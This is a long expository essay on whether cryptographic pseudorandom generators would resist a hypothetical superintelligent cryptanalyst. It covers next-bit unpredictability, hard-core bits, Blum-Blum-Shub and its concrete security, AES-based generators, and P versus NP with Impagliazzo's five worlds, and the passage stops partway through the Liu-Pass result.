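# Whether cryptographic pseudorandomness would withstand a superintelligent cryptanalyst

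## What pseudorandomness promises, and against whom

A pseudorandom generator is a public algorithm that stretches a short secret string of random bits, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. Computers use these generators for encryption, simulations and lotteries because truly random bits are slow and costly to collect. Nobody has proved that any generator of the kind cryptographers need is secure. The case for each one depends on the belief that some mathematical problem is hard, and so far that belief has been tested mostly by human mathematicians.

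Suppose a port authority inspects one of its sixteen warehouses each day, chosen by the next four bits of output from a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed. A smuggler has watched every inspection so far and knows which generator the authority uses. The smuggler has help from a superintelligent cryptanalyst, which is far better than all human experts at finding attacks but has finite computing power and no access to the seed. Can the cryptanalyst predict tomorrow's warehouse with a probability higher than one in sixteen?

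Cryptographers always assume the attacker knows the algorithm, so the seed has to be the only secret. One reason for this assumption, according to the University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 2* (2026), is that hiding the algorithm gains nothing, because any detail worth hiding can go into the secret key instead.

### Seeds, generators and tests

In a toy version, there are two warehouses, north and south, and the seed is a number from 0 to 15, which takes four bits to write. Each day the authority inspects the south warehouse if its current number is 8 or more, and the north one otherwise. To get the next day's number, it multiplies the current one by 5, adds 3, and takes the remainder on division by 16. From seed 8 the numbers run 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0. The inspections go south three times, north once, south four times, then north, and a passer-by would see no rule in that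 order.

A distinguisher is an algorithm that takes a string and tries to determine whether it came from the generator or from fair coin tosses. The textbook chapter *Private-Key Encryption* gives a simple example. A bad generator copies its seed and appends one bit, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. The distinguisher counts the ones and answers "generator" if the count is even. It gives that answer every time on the generator's output and half the time on truly random bits. The difference between those two rates is its advantage, here 1/2.

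Much smaller advantages still matter, because an attacker can combine evidence from many samples. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) gives the example of a sampler that outputs slightly too many ones. A test that looks at one eight-bit sample has an advantage of about 0.215, which rises to 0.751 with 20 samples and 0.998 with 200. Cryptographers therefore accept only tiny advantages, such as 2^-127.

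The same lecture has a sampler in which every bit and every pair of bits is balanced, but the second, third and sixth bits always contain an even number of ones. Someone checking only for biased bits or correlated pairs would pass it. A tester using routine linear algebra would find the pattern without knowing in advance which bits to check. For decades people judged generators by running a list of such tests, but a generator that passed them all could still fail a new one. In the 1980s cryptographers began requiring a pseudorandom generator to pass every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet.

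This is a strong promise, and it covers the smuggler. Goldreich (2008) proves in *Pseudorandom Generators* that any efficient procedure works essentially as well on a generator's output as on real coin tosses. If the smuggler's software evaded the inspector noticeably more often when the authority used the generator than when it rolled dice, the software would itself be an efficient test that the generator fails.

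### Predicting the next bit

The smuggler wants to predict tomorrow's pick and has little interest in telling a generator from coin flips. *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* (Blum and Micali, 1984) bases its definition on this kind of prediction. A generator passes the paper's next-bit test if no efficient algorithm that has seen the output so far, but not the seed, can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

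A generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit. Unpredictability is therefore as strong a requirement as passing every test, even though prediction is only one kind of test. Blum and Micali credit the theorem to Andrew Yao, and textbooks usually cite Yao's *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (1982), which set up a theory of the information that feasible computation can reach. Reyzin, in *Pseudorandom Generators*, notes that the theorem is not in that paper, and that Yao found the proof afterwards and never published it.

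Anyone who can predict the generator's next bit can tell its output from coin tosses by checking whether the predictions come true. Conversely, suppose a test can tell a million bits of output from coin tosses with some advantage ε. We can run it on mixed strings that begin with bits from the generator and end with coin tosses. As the generated part grows one bit at a time from nothing to the whole string, the rate at which the test outputs "generator" rises by ε in all, so at least one of the million steps must raise it by a millionth of ε or more. That step replaces a single coin toss with the generator's true next bit. To predict that bit better than chance, a predictor puts a random guess after the generated bits, fills the rest of the string with coin tosses, and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test outputs "generator" and flips it otherwise.

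Converting a test into a predictor loses most of the advantage. A test with an advantage of one in a hundred yields a predictor that is right perhaps 50.000001 per cent of the time. The theorem is more useful to the defender in reverse, because a tight enough limit on next-bit prediction also rules out every other efficient attack on the output. It also means that the order of the bits doesn't matter. Reyzin shows that a generator's output is just as pseudorandom when read backwards, so a smuggler who sees this month's inspections cannot efficiently work out last month's either.

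### Why the output gives the seed away

All of this holds only against efficient attackers, and no cleverer design could remove the restriction. In the toy, the smuggler can write out what each of the sixteen seeds would produce and cross off those that disagree with the inspections. If the true seed is 8, it goes like this:

| Inspections seen | Seeds that still fit |
|---|---|
| none | all sixteen |
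| south | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| south, south | 8, 11, 12, 14, 15 |
| south, south, south | 8, 12, 15 |
| south, south, south, north | 8, 15 |
| south, south, south, north, south | 8 |

After five days only one seed is left, so the smuggler can calculate every later inspection. No other seed would take longer to identify.

A real seed might have 128 bits. It can then produce at most 2^128 different outputs, however long each one runs. There are 2^148 strings of 148 bits, so at most about one in a million of them can ever come out of the generator. Turned round, if a wrong seed agrees with the observed bits only by luck, the expected number of wrong seeds that fit 148 bits is 2^128 divided by 2^148, again about one in a million. At four bits a day the authority gives out 148 bits in 37 days. After five weeks or so, then, the inspections normally fix the seed, and with it the schedule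 for every year to come. (Normally, because a generator could have seeds whose outputs part ways only later.)

A reasoner with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possibility. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023) shows that, for a generator that stretches k bits to m, this exhaustive search distinguishes the output from random bits with an advantage of at least 1 − 2^(k−m). The obstacle is the number of seeds, which for 128 bits is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

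True randomness gives a different kind of protection. If the authority rolls a fair sixteen-sided die each morning, all sixteen choices are equally likely on the 38th day, whatever happened on the first 37. There is no seed to find and nothing to calculate, so even an infinitely powerful reasoner would be right only one time in sixteen, like anyone else. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. A pseudorandom generator gives computational security, which holds against attackers with limited computing power, provided the underlying problem really is hard.

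The distinction goes back to Claude Shannon, whose *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* examines how secure a cipher is when the enemy has unlimited time and manpower. An earlier memorandum, Shannon (1945), examines how much intercepted text it takes to leave a single solution, and the table above gives that amount for the toy. Shannon also proved that a message has perfect secrecy, meaning it is safe against unlimited attackers, only if the secret key is at least as long as the message. Two parties who want to share a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must first share a gigabyte of random key, and a generator lets them share 128 bits instead.

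So the output contains all the information the attacker needs, and the problem is to run a public calculation backwards. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate. The Ottawa complexity notes mention an even simpler one, in which each output bit is the majority of five input bits whose positions are picked at random beforehand and published. Anyone can compute the output quickly. Finding an input that produces it may be very hard, though nobody has proved that it is. Goldreich explains that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, though one direction is harder to prove than the other.

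### What "stronger" can mean

Blum and Micali use a coin toss to explain how randomness depends on the attacker and the attacker's equipment. If you bet before the toss, you win half the time. If you bet while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the result, but you still win half the time, even with a pocket calculator. With a computer that photographs the spinning coin and solves the equations of motion before it lands, you might win 51 per cent of the time.

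Goldreich's version of the story adds a player who has excellent instruments trained on the coin but cannot process the readings fast enough, and so still wins only half the time. Having good access to the coin is therefore different from being able to calculate the result. For generators, it helps to divide the ability to calculate further, into computing power and knowledge of a good method.

More computing power lets an attacker try more seeds per second, but faster computers alone favour the defender, who can buy them too. *Private-Key Encryption* describes a hypothetical scheme in which everyone's computers become four times as fast. The honest users use the extra speed to double their key length, and their own work still takes 3.2 seconds. The attacker goes from needing three weeks for a 2^-40 chance of success to needing thirteen weeks for a 2^-80 chance.

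A better algorithm can make the number of seeds irrelevant. In the toy generator, each pick is the opposite of the one eight days before, a flaw that the table doesn't use. A smuggler who notices this can predict every pick from the ninth day on without learning the seed. The toy is a linear congruential generator. Generators of this kind pass the traditional statistical tests, but Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* describes them as completely predictable.

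The best illustration is one of the two generators in *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Blum, Blum and Shub, 1986). It takes a secret prime P and outputs the decimal digits of 1/P, so P = 7 gives 142857142857... For a suitable large prime, the digits are very evenly mixed and take an astronomically long time to repeat, and some questions about them are as hard as a well-known hard problem. But if P has n digits, any 2n + 1 consecutive digits of output are enough to recover it quickly. For P = 7, that means three digits. Only one fraction with a one-digit denominator lies between 0.142 and 0.143, and it is 1/7. For a 100-digit prime, trial and error would take something like 10^99 attempts, while the shortcut needs 201 digits of output and very little computing. The saving comes from a better method rather than a faster computer. Barak's *Pseudorandomness* gives a similar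 example from nature, where the movements of the planets looked arbitrary until early astronomers found the order in them.

Better access means attacking the machine or the people who run it instead of the mathematics, for instance by reading the seed out of memory or bribing whoever chose it. No generator protects against an attacker who has the seed.

By definition, the superintelligent cryptanalyst lacks the seed and has finite computing power, so its advantage has to come from better algorithms. No one knows whether such algorithms exist for the generators now in use. The Ottawa lecturer tells students that most of the schemes in the course are thought to be extremely secure, but that a brilliant mind breaking all of them cannot be ruled out.

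### Security in the limit and security in fact

Cryptographers define "efficient" in two ways. The asymptotic definition lets the seed length n grow without limit. An attack is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n^3. An advantage is negligible if it eventually stays below 1/n, 1/n^2, 1/n^3 and so on for every power of n. A generator is asymptotically secure if every efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage.

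The definition has the advantage of not depending on anyone's hardware, and most theorems about generators use it. But it concerns only large enough n, and the theorems often don't specify how large. *Private-Key Encryption* describes a hypothetical attack that runs for n^3 minutes and succeeds with probability 2^40 divided by 2^n. That probability is negligible, so the attack doesn't affect the scheme's asymptotic security. Yet at n = 40 the attacker is sure to succeed within about six weeks, and at n = 50 has roughly one chance in a thousand after three months.

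Under the concrete definition, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure, for specific numbers t and ε, if no attacker who runs for time t succeeds with probability above ε. The port authority needs this kind of statement because it has one seed of one length, but such statements are much harder to obtain. In practice, people quote bits of security. NIST, the American standards institute, assigns a system S bits if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations, and recognises strengths of 112, 128, 192 and 256. Such a figure can only reflect the best known attack, so it is an upper limit on the generator's real strength, and the discovery of a better attack can lower it at any time.

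A generator can satisfy either notion of security without satisfying the other. Suppose an attack could break a generator with an n-bit seed in n^20 steps. Because n^20 is a polynomial, the generator would not be asymptotically secure. With a 128-bit seed, though, the attack would need 2^140 steps, about four thousand times as many as trying every seed. An extreme case is a galactic algorithm, which is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur. Two functions from *Private-Key Encryption* illustrate how this can happen if we read them as running times. An attack that takes n^(log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, eventually becomes faster than one that takes 2^√n steps, but only for seeds longer than 65,536 bits. At 1,024 bits, the first attack takes 2^100 steps and the second takes 2^32.

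An attack that takes 2^(n/3) steps on an n-bit seed could be practical without contradicting any theorem about asymptotic security, because its running time is still exponential. With a 128-bit seed, it takes about 2^43 steps, which a 4 GHz processor would finish in about half an hour at one step per cycle.

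## How a hard problem is turned into unpredictable bits

A one-way function makes it hard to recover a whole input, but an attacker can break a pseudorandom generator just by predicting its output slightly better than chance. A generator therefore needs individual bits that nobody can predict, and a one-way function doesn't automatically supply them. For example, a function could copy half of its input into its output and apply a one-way function to the other half. It would still be one-way, but anyone could read half of the input.

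The function that Blum and Micali used in their own generator has a milder form of this flaw. It raises a fixed number g to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime p. Finding x from the result is the discrete logarithm problem, which most cryptographers believe is hard for ordinary computers. Yet anyone can tell whether x is odd or even. With p = 11 and g = 2, raising the result to the fifth power and dividing by 11 again leaves a remainder of 1 if x is even and 10 if x is odd. Telling whether x lies in the lower or upper half of its range is much harder. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could guess this noticeably better than chance could also find x itself.

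A hard-core bit of a function f is easy to compute from the input x, but no efficient algorithm given only f(x) can guess it noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

### One extra bit

For some years, each candidate function needed its own proof that a particular bit was hard-core. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found a bit that works for all of them. Their construction uses a public random string r as long as the input x. The hard-core bit is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, then r selects the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1. Their sum is odd, so the hard-core bit is 1.

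This bit is hard to guess because a program that always got it right, given f(x) and r, could be used to find x. With r = 1000 it would return the first bit of x, with r = 0100 the second, and so on. A program that is right 90 per cent of the time might fail on exactly those strings, but it can instead be run on a random r and again on the same r with the first position flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1, and the program gets both right at least 80 per cent of the time. A majority vote over many random choices of r then gives the first bit of x.

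At 51 per cent this no longer works, because at least one of the two answers could be wrong up to 98 per cent of the time. Goldreich and Levin instead build a list of candidates for x, one bit at a time, and drop every beginning that fits the program's answers too poorly. Each possible x has a score, which is the share of strings r on which the program's answers fit that x minus the share on which they don't. The squares of these scores add up to at most 1 over all possible x. A program that is right 51 per cent of the time gives the true x a score of 0.02, and 0.02 squared is 0.0004, so at most 2,500 candidates can score that high, which keeps the list short. The attacker computes f for each candidate and keeps the one that gives the right output.

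The easiest way to build a generator is to start from a one-way permutation, a one-way function that produces each n-bit string from exactly one n-bit input. If x is truly random, so is f(x). *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) describes a generator that takes x and r as its seed and outputs f(x), r and the hard-core bit. It turns 2n random bits into 2n + 1. The first 2n are truly random, and the last looks random to anyone who cannot invert f.

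Yao's earlier method cut the input into pieces and applied f to each piece separately. An input of k^4 bits gave pieces of only k bits, so an input of about a million bits gave 32-bit pieces, and a laptop can try all four billion values of each. The theorem was correct for large enough inputs, but the construction gave no protection at any practical size.

### From one bit to many

Blum and Micali's method for getting more bits is to keep a secret state x, output only its hard-core bit, replace x with f(x), and repeat.

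Their version outputs the bits in reverse order, which makes the proof short. Suppose a program can predict the next bit of this reversed stream, and that y = f(x) is known but x is not. Anyone can compute f(y), f(f(y)) and so on, and the hard-core bits of y and these later values. In reverse order, those bits are the start of a normal generator output, and the next bit is the hard-core bit of x. The program can therefore guess the hard-core bit of x from y, and by Goldreich and Levin's argument it can be used to invert f. An argument like this, which turns any attack on a scheme into a solution to the problem assumed to be hard, is called a reduction.

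An attacker who has only a test, and no predictor, can still turn the one into the other by mixing generator output with coin tosses, as before. Cryptographers call this the hybrid argument. Suppose the output has four bits, and a test answers "generator" on 50 per cent of random strings and 58 per cent of real outputs. Its rate on the mixed strings might run like this:

| Bits taken from the generator | Test answers "generator" |
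|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 58% |

The biggest jump is four points, when the second bit changes from a coin toss to the real bit. A predictor built at that step guesses the second bit correctly 54 per cent of the time. An attacker who doesn't know where the biggest jump is can pick a step at random and will be right 52 per cent of the time on average, because the four jumps add up to eight points, or two each on average. In general, a test with advantage e on m bits gives a next-bit predictor with an advantage of at least e/m.

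### Any one-way function will do

Most candidate one-way functions are not permutations. The product of two large primes, for instance, is never even or prime, so it doesn't look like a random string. Several inputs may also share one output, which loses some of the seed's randomness.

Håstad and colleagues showed how to repair both defects in any one-way function. Their construction runs f on a huge number of independent random inputs (2,000n^6 in the more efficient version). A single output may be very uneven, but the total randomness in a large batch is predictable, like the total of many dice. Hash functions then condense the batch into shorter strings that are almost perfectly even. The construction hashes the outputs and the hard-core bits, and it also hashes the inputs to recover the randomness that f lost. The result is slightly longer than the seed because the hard-core bits look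 more random than they are.

The construction needs a very long seed. Following the paper's steps literally takes a seed of n^34 bits for a function with n-bit inputs, and the more direct version takes n^10. With 128-bit inputs, n^10 bits is about 150 million terabytes. The paper calls both versions unsuitable for practical use. Holenstein, in *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, reduced the seed length to roughly n^4 (log n)^2 for functions that satisfy a stronger hardness assumption, or about 1.6 gigabytes if we ignore constant factors. Haitner, Harnik and Reingold (2013), in *On the Power of the Randomized Iterate*, describe the theorem as a plausibility result, which seems right. Simplifying it has taken decades, and Mazor and Pass (2023), in *Counting Unpredictable Bits*, were still looking for a construction with a simple proof.

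The theorem implies that a superintelligent cryptanalyst could eliminate pseudorandom generators altogether only by finding efficient ways to invert every one-way function, including those nobody has thought of yet. The same is true of private-key encryption and digital signatures. Håstad and colleagues cite strong evidence that agreeing on a secret over a public channel requires more than a one-way function, so public-key encryption could be broken even if generators survived.

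A generator produces its bits in order, so reaching a value far along the sequence can mean computing everything before it. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to turn a generator into a pseudorandom function, which uses a short secret key to compute a random-looking value for any input directly. If the generator is secure, no efficient attacker can tell the function's values from those of a truly random function, even by choosing the inputs. Storing a truly random function from 128 bits to 128 bits would require a table of 2^135 bits.

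The construction needs only a 128-bit key and a generator that doubles the length of its seed. The generator expands the key to 256 bits, which are split into a left and a right half. Each half can serve as a seed in turn, so the halves form a binary tree. Each bit of the input selects a half, with 0 for left and 1 for right. For an input that begins 011, the function takes the left half, runs the generator on it, takes the right half, runs the generator again, and takes the right half again. After 128 steps, the last half selected is the function's value. The tree has 2^128 ends, but each evaluation computes only one path.

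The hybrid argument also applies here. An attacker who asks for a million values of the function uses at most 128 million runs of the generator, and the proof replaces their outputs with true randomness one at a time. An attack on the function with advantage e therefore gives an attack on the generator with advantage at least e divided by 128 million.

### A generator that rests on factoring

The standard example of a generator with a proof is Blum-Blum-Shub, the other design in the 1986 paper by Blum and colleagues. It uses a modulus N, which can be public, made by multiplying two secret primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4. At every step the generator squares its state, keeps the remainder on division by N, and outputs 1 if the new state is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 253, which is 11 × 23, and starting value 3, it runs as follows:

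| Square of the previous state | New state | Output bit |
|---|---|---|
| 3² = 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9² = 81 | 81 | 1 |
| 81² = 6,561 = 25 × 253 + 236 | 236 | 0 |
| 236² = 55,696 = 220 × 253 + 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 36² = 1,296 = 5 × 253 + 31 | 31 | 1 |
| 31² = 961 = 3 × 253 + 202 | 202 | 0 |

Running the generator backwards means taking square roots modulo N, which is as hard as factoring N. If N is 253, for example, the number 9 has four square roots: 3, 118, 135 and 250. Suppose someone has a program that finds the root the generator used. They pick a number at random, say 135, square it to get 9, and give 9 to the program, which returns 3. The difference between 135 and 3 is 132, and the largest number that divides both 132 and 253 is 11, so they have factored N.

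Only one of the four roots, 3, is itself the remainder of a square (16² = 256 leaves 3). Every state the generator can reach has exactly one such root, so squaring permutes those states and Blum and Micali's argument applies. Blum and colleagues' proof first assumed that remainders of squares are hard to recognise. They then added a note that a new theorem by other researchers let them assume only that factoring is hard.

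### What is left of the proof at real sizes

Sidorenko and Schoenmakers (2005), in *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator*, calculated how much computation the chain of reductions takes. The earlier test, with an advantage of one in a hundred on a million bits, yields a predictor with an advantage δ of one in a hundred million. Recovering an earlier state takes about 2n(ln n)/δ² runs of that predictor, where n is the length of N in bits, because a majority vote needs about 1/δ² votes to reveal a bias of δ. Factoring N takes about twice as many runs, or about 2.8 × 10^20 for a 1,024-bit modulus.

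A modulus of that length is usually rated at 80 bits of security, so factoring it should take about 2^80, or 1.2 × 10^24, steps. Dividing this by the reduction's overhead gives the proof's guarantee, which is only that the test takes more than about 4,000 steps. Any test that reads a million bits takes at least a million steps anyway, so the theorem rules out nothing. A 3,072-bit modulus is usually rated at 128 bits, and the same calculation gives a guarantee of about 58 bits, or 2^58 steps. Both guarantees assume a favourable case in which the predictor is equally good on every input. The general reduction has a larger overhead, so its guarantees are weaker.

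The weak guarantee doesn't provide an attack, and the generator may well be as hard to break as factoring, but the proof doesn't establish that at these sizes. Davis, Green and colleagues, in *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*, found the same problem in a related generator that is part of an international standard. For that generator, the reduction would take far longer than trying every possible internal state.

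### If factoring becomes easy

If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, with a quantum computer or a new algorithm, it would still be true that anyone who can predict Blum-Blum-Shub can factor N. But this would no longer be a reason to think that nobody can predict it.

Easy factoring would also remove two practical protections. A thief who copies the generator's current state can always compute later output, but needs the factors of N to recover earlier output. If factoring were easy, a single leak would reveal every past inspection. Blum and colleagues proposed a public-key scheme in which the sender hides a message with the generator's output and publishes the next state. Anyone who could factor N could run the generator backwards from that state and read the message.

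The smuggler, however, sees only output bits. In the example with N = 253, there are 55 possible starting states, and only one of them gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The smuggler can find it by trial and error, without using the factors, and then knows that the state after 202 is 71 and the next bit is 1. With a 2,048-bit modulus, there are roughly 2^2046 possible starting states. Knowing the factors doesn't obviously help, because taking a square root requires the whole state and each output bit reveals only whether the state is odd.

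Davis and colleagues looked hard for a way round this in the Micali-Schnorr generator, because the standard recommends particular moduli and whoever made them could have kept the factors. The generator raises its state to a fixed power modulo N, outputs the lower part of the result and keeps the upper part as its next state. The researchers proved that the design stays secure if an ideal random permutation that everyone can invert replaces the powering step. An attacker who can invert the powering step would therefore also have to exploit the algebra of powers. The researchers found attacks of this sort on related generators, one of them with moduli specially built to allow it. For the standard generator in general, they could neither find an attack nor rule one out.

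A superintelligent cryptanalyst that had learned to factor large numbers would still need another discovery to predict Blum-Blum-Shub from its output, though nobody has shown that this discovery would be difficult.

### What the proofs are worth against a superintelligence

A reduction applies to every attacker, however intelligent, because it uses only the inputs and outputs of the attacker's program. If a superintelligent cryptanalyst could predict Blum-Blum-Shub well enough and quickly enough, its program plus routine arithmetic would factor large numbers.

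But the cryptanalyst might be able to factor large numbers. The proof doesn't show that factoring is hard, and whether any one-way functions exist is an open question. The proof ties the generator's security to a problem that mathematicians have studied for centuries, so the generator can't have a weakness of its own that only its designers had a chance to notice. This gives some assurance against human attackers, who have had just as long to study the problem, but less against a reasoner for whom a famous problem may be no harder than an obscure one.

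### The generators in everyday use

Almost no computer gets its random bits from a generator of this kind. The common designs take a cipher or a hash function and assume directly that its output looks random:

- AES in counter mode uses the seed as the key of AES, the standard block cipher, and encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each encryption gives 128 bits, enough for 32 days of warehouse picks.
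- ChaCha20 puts a 256-bit key, a counter and some fixed values into a table of 512 bits and scrambles it with 20 rounds of additions, rotations and exclusive-ors. Anyone could undo the rounds, so the last step adds the original table to the scrambled one. The sum is the output.
- Hash-based designs feed a secret state and a counter into a hash function such as SHA-256 and output the result.

Besides this core, a complete generator has machinery that collects the seed from physical noise, replaces the key after producing output so that a later leak won't expose earlier bits, and mixes in fresh noise from time to time.

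Proofs still apply here, but only to how the generator uses AES. AES in counter mode never produces the same block twice under one key, whereas truly random blocks would eventually repeat. A test that looks for repeats therefore gains an advantage of about q²/2^129 after q blocks, or 2^-65 after 2^32 blocks (about 69 gigabytes). Apart from that, telling the output from random bits is exactly as hard as telling AES from a random permutation. The proof has almost none of the losses that weaken Blum-Blum-Shub, but it assumes that the latter task is hard, and no one has reduced that assumption to a simpler problem.

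Speed is the main reason for the choice. Squaring a 2,048-bit number and reducing it takes roughly 1,500 multiplications of 64-bit numbers and yields one bit. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers show that taking more bits per squaring can be worthwhile, and one of their examples takes five. A processor with built-in AES instructions produces 128 bits in about a dozen clock cycles.

Stanford University's *The Blum-Micali Generator* compares the Blum-Micali method with an obvious home-made one, in which a cipher such as DES repeatedly encrypts its own state and outputs a few bits each time. Outputting hard-core bits instead would be a compromise between the two approaches, and the designer would have to assume only that nobody can recover the cipher's key. A cryptanalyst who found slight patterns in AES output, but no way to recover the key, could not exploit them. Such a generator is slower and needs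 a longer seed, which has kept it out of ordinary use, but the slowness would matter little to an authority that needs four bits a day.

Blum-Blum-Shub and AES both rest on unproved assumptions, so I think the choice between them should depend on which assumption a much better mathematician would be more likely to overturn, not on whether there is a security proof.

Factoring gives a superintelligent cryptanalyst more structure to exploit than AES does. A modulus needs about 3,072 bits to reach 128 bits of security because known factoring algorithms are already far faster than trial and error, and a large quantum computer would be faster still. AES gets about the same security from a 128-bit key, since no published attack on the full cipher does much better than trying every key. On that evidence, an authority worried about such a cryptanalyst is better off with AES or ChaCha20, preferably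 with a 256-bit key, than with a generator whose security proof assumes that factoring is hard.

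## Whether such hard problems exist

Preferring AES to factoring makes sense only if some functions are hard to invert. A proof that such functions exist would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science.

P is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the set of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. This is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, which are equivalent in that a fast algorithm for any of them would give a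 fast algorithm for the rest. If P = NP, every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

Finding a generator's seed is a problem in NP, because anyone can check a proposed seed by running the generator and comparing the output. If P = NP, the smuggler can quickly find out whether any seed beginning with 0 fits the inspections so far. If one does, the smuggler writes down 0 as the first bit, and otherwise writes down 1. The smuggler then does the same for each remaining bit, keeping the bits already found, and after 128 steps has a seed that fits. The same procedure inverts any function that is easy to compute, so one-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP.

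### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

P ≠ NP may not be enough, though. It means only that every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, and those inputs could be very rare. A seed is random, so a generator needs a problem that is hard on almost all random inputs.

Even if P ≠ NP, a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on random inputs. One example is three-colouring, the NP-complete task of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Suppose a network has 100 points, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. On average, it contains about 61,000 groups of four points that are all linked to one another, and any such group makes three-colouring impossible. A program that searches for one of these groups and answers "impossible" when it finds one will quickly give the right answer on practically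 every such network.

Nobody knows how to prove that NP-complete problems are hard on average by assuming only that they are hard in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2006) that one natural kind of reduction, which chooses all its test inputs in advance, can't provide such a proof unless the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes collapses. Few researchers expect that collapse.

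A one-way function also requires that whoever sets the problem knows a solution, as the port authority knows its seed. Random problems could be hard for everyone, including the person who made them up, and then nobody could build a generator from them.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, and we don't know which one we live in.

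| World | What is true there | Pseudorandom generators | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No | No |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | No | No |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but no one-way functions exist | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Yes | No |
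| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes | Yes |

Impagliazzo explained his five possible worlds with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem he cannot solve. In Algorithmica, the teacher has no chance. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but cannot solve them either, so has no answer to show the class. In Minicrypt, the teacher can start from a solution and construct a problem from which Gauss cannot recover it. In Cryptomania, the teacher can even agree on a secret with another pupil while Gauss listens to every word.

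Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania. A superintelligent cryptanalyst might discover that we live in a worse world, but it could not change which world we live in, because the worlds differ in mathematical facts.

The port authority needs only Minicrypt. It never has to send its seed over a public channel, because an employee can carry a copy to any second office. Losing public-key encryption would therefore not compromise its schedule, as long as one-way functions remained hard to invert.

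An idealised case shows why such problems might exist. Suppose everyone can look up values of a completely random function but can't learn about it in any other way. The function is one-way, because the only way to invert it is to try inputs. Two strangers can also use it to agree on a secret, by a method that goes back to Ralph Merkle in the 1970s. If there are a trillion possible inputs, each stranger looks up a million at random. The first publishes the results, and the second announces one that matches their own, if there is one. This happens about 63 per cent of the time, and both then know the input that produced the match. An eavesdropper has to look up about half a trillion inputs to find it.

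Two strangers who do a million units of work to agree on a secret key can force an eavesdropper to do about a million times a million. Impagliazzo and Rudich (1989), in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-Way Permutations*, proved that no method relying only on a random function can make the eavesdropper's work more than polynomial in the strangers' work. Barak and Mahmoody (2009), in *Merkle Puzzles Are Optimal*, proved that the eavesdropper never needs more than about the square of their work. Inverting the random function takes exponentially many look-ups. Public-key encryption that does better than squaring needs a function with extra structure, which a pseudorandom generator does not need and which may also help an attacker.

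### One function that stands for all the others

There are infinitely many candidate one-way functions, but Leonid Levin's *One-Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* (1987) reduced the question of whether any exist to a question about a single function. This function treats the first part of its input as a computer program and the rest as data. It runs the program on the data for a limited number of steps, about the square of the input length, and outputs the program together with the result.

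If any one-way function exists, Levin's function is hard to invert on some fixed share of its inputs. The limit on steps doesn't rule out slow one-way functions, because padding a slow function's input with unused bits makes its running time short relative to the input's length. Some fixed share of the inputs to Levin's function begin with the program for the padded function, and anyone who can invert Levin's function on those inputs can invert the one-way function. Combining many independent copies of Levin's function gives a function that is hard to invert on nearly all inputs.

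Levin's function cannot protect an actual secret. A given 1,000-bit program comes up at random once in 2^1000 tries, so one would need roughly that many copies of the function. But an attacker who found a fast way to invert it would have broken every pseudorandom generator, including those that nobody has designed yet.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-Way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a more natural problem with the same property. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. A million zeros have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost never have one much shorter than a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten or more bits. It is therefore easy to guess a random string's complexity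 to within a few bits, and the hard part is computing it exactly.

They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if there is a fixed c such that every efficient algorithm gets the exact value wrong on at least a 1/n^c fraction of random strings of length n.

For one direction, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a random length and a random program of that length, runs the program for the allotted time, and outputs the length and the result. Somebody who could invert this function could find the shortest program that prints any given string in that time by trying length 1, then length 2, and so on until one worked. So if the shortest length is hard to find, the function is hard to invert.

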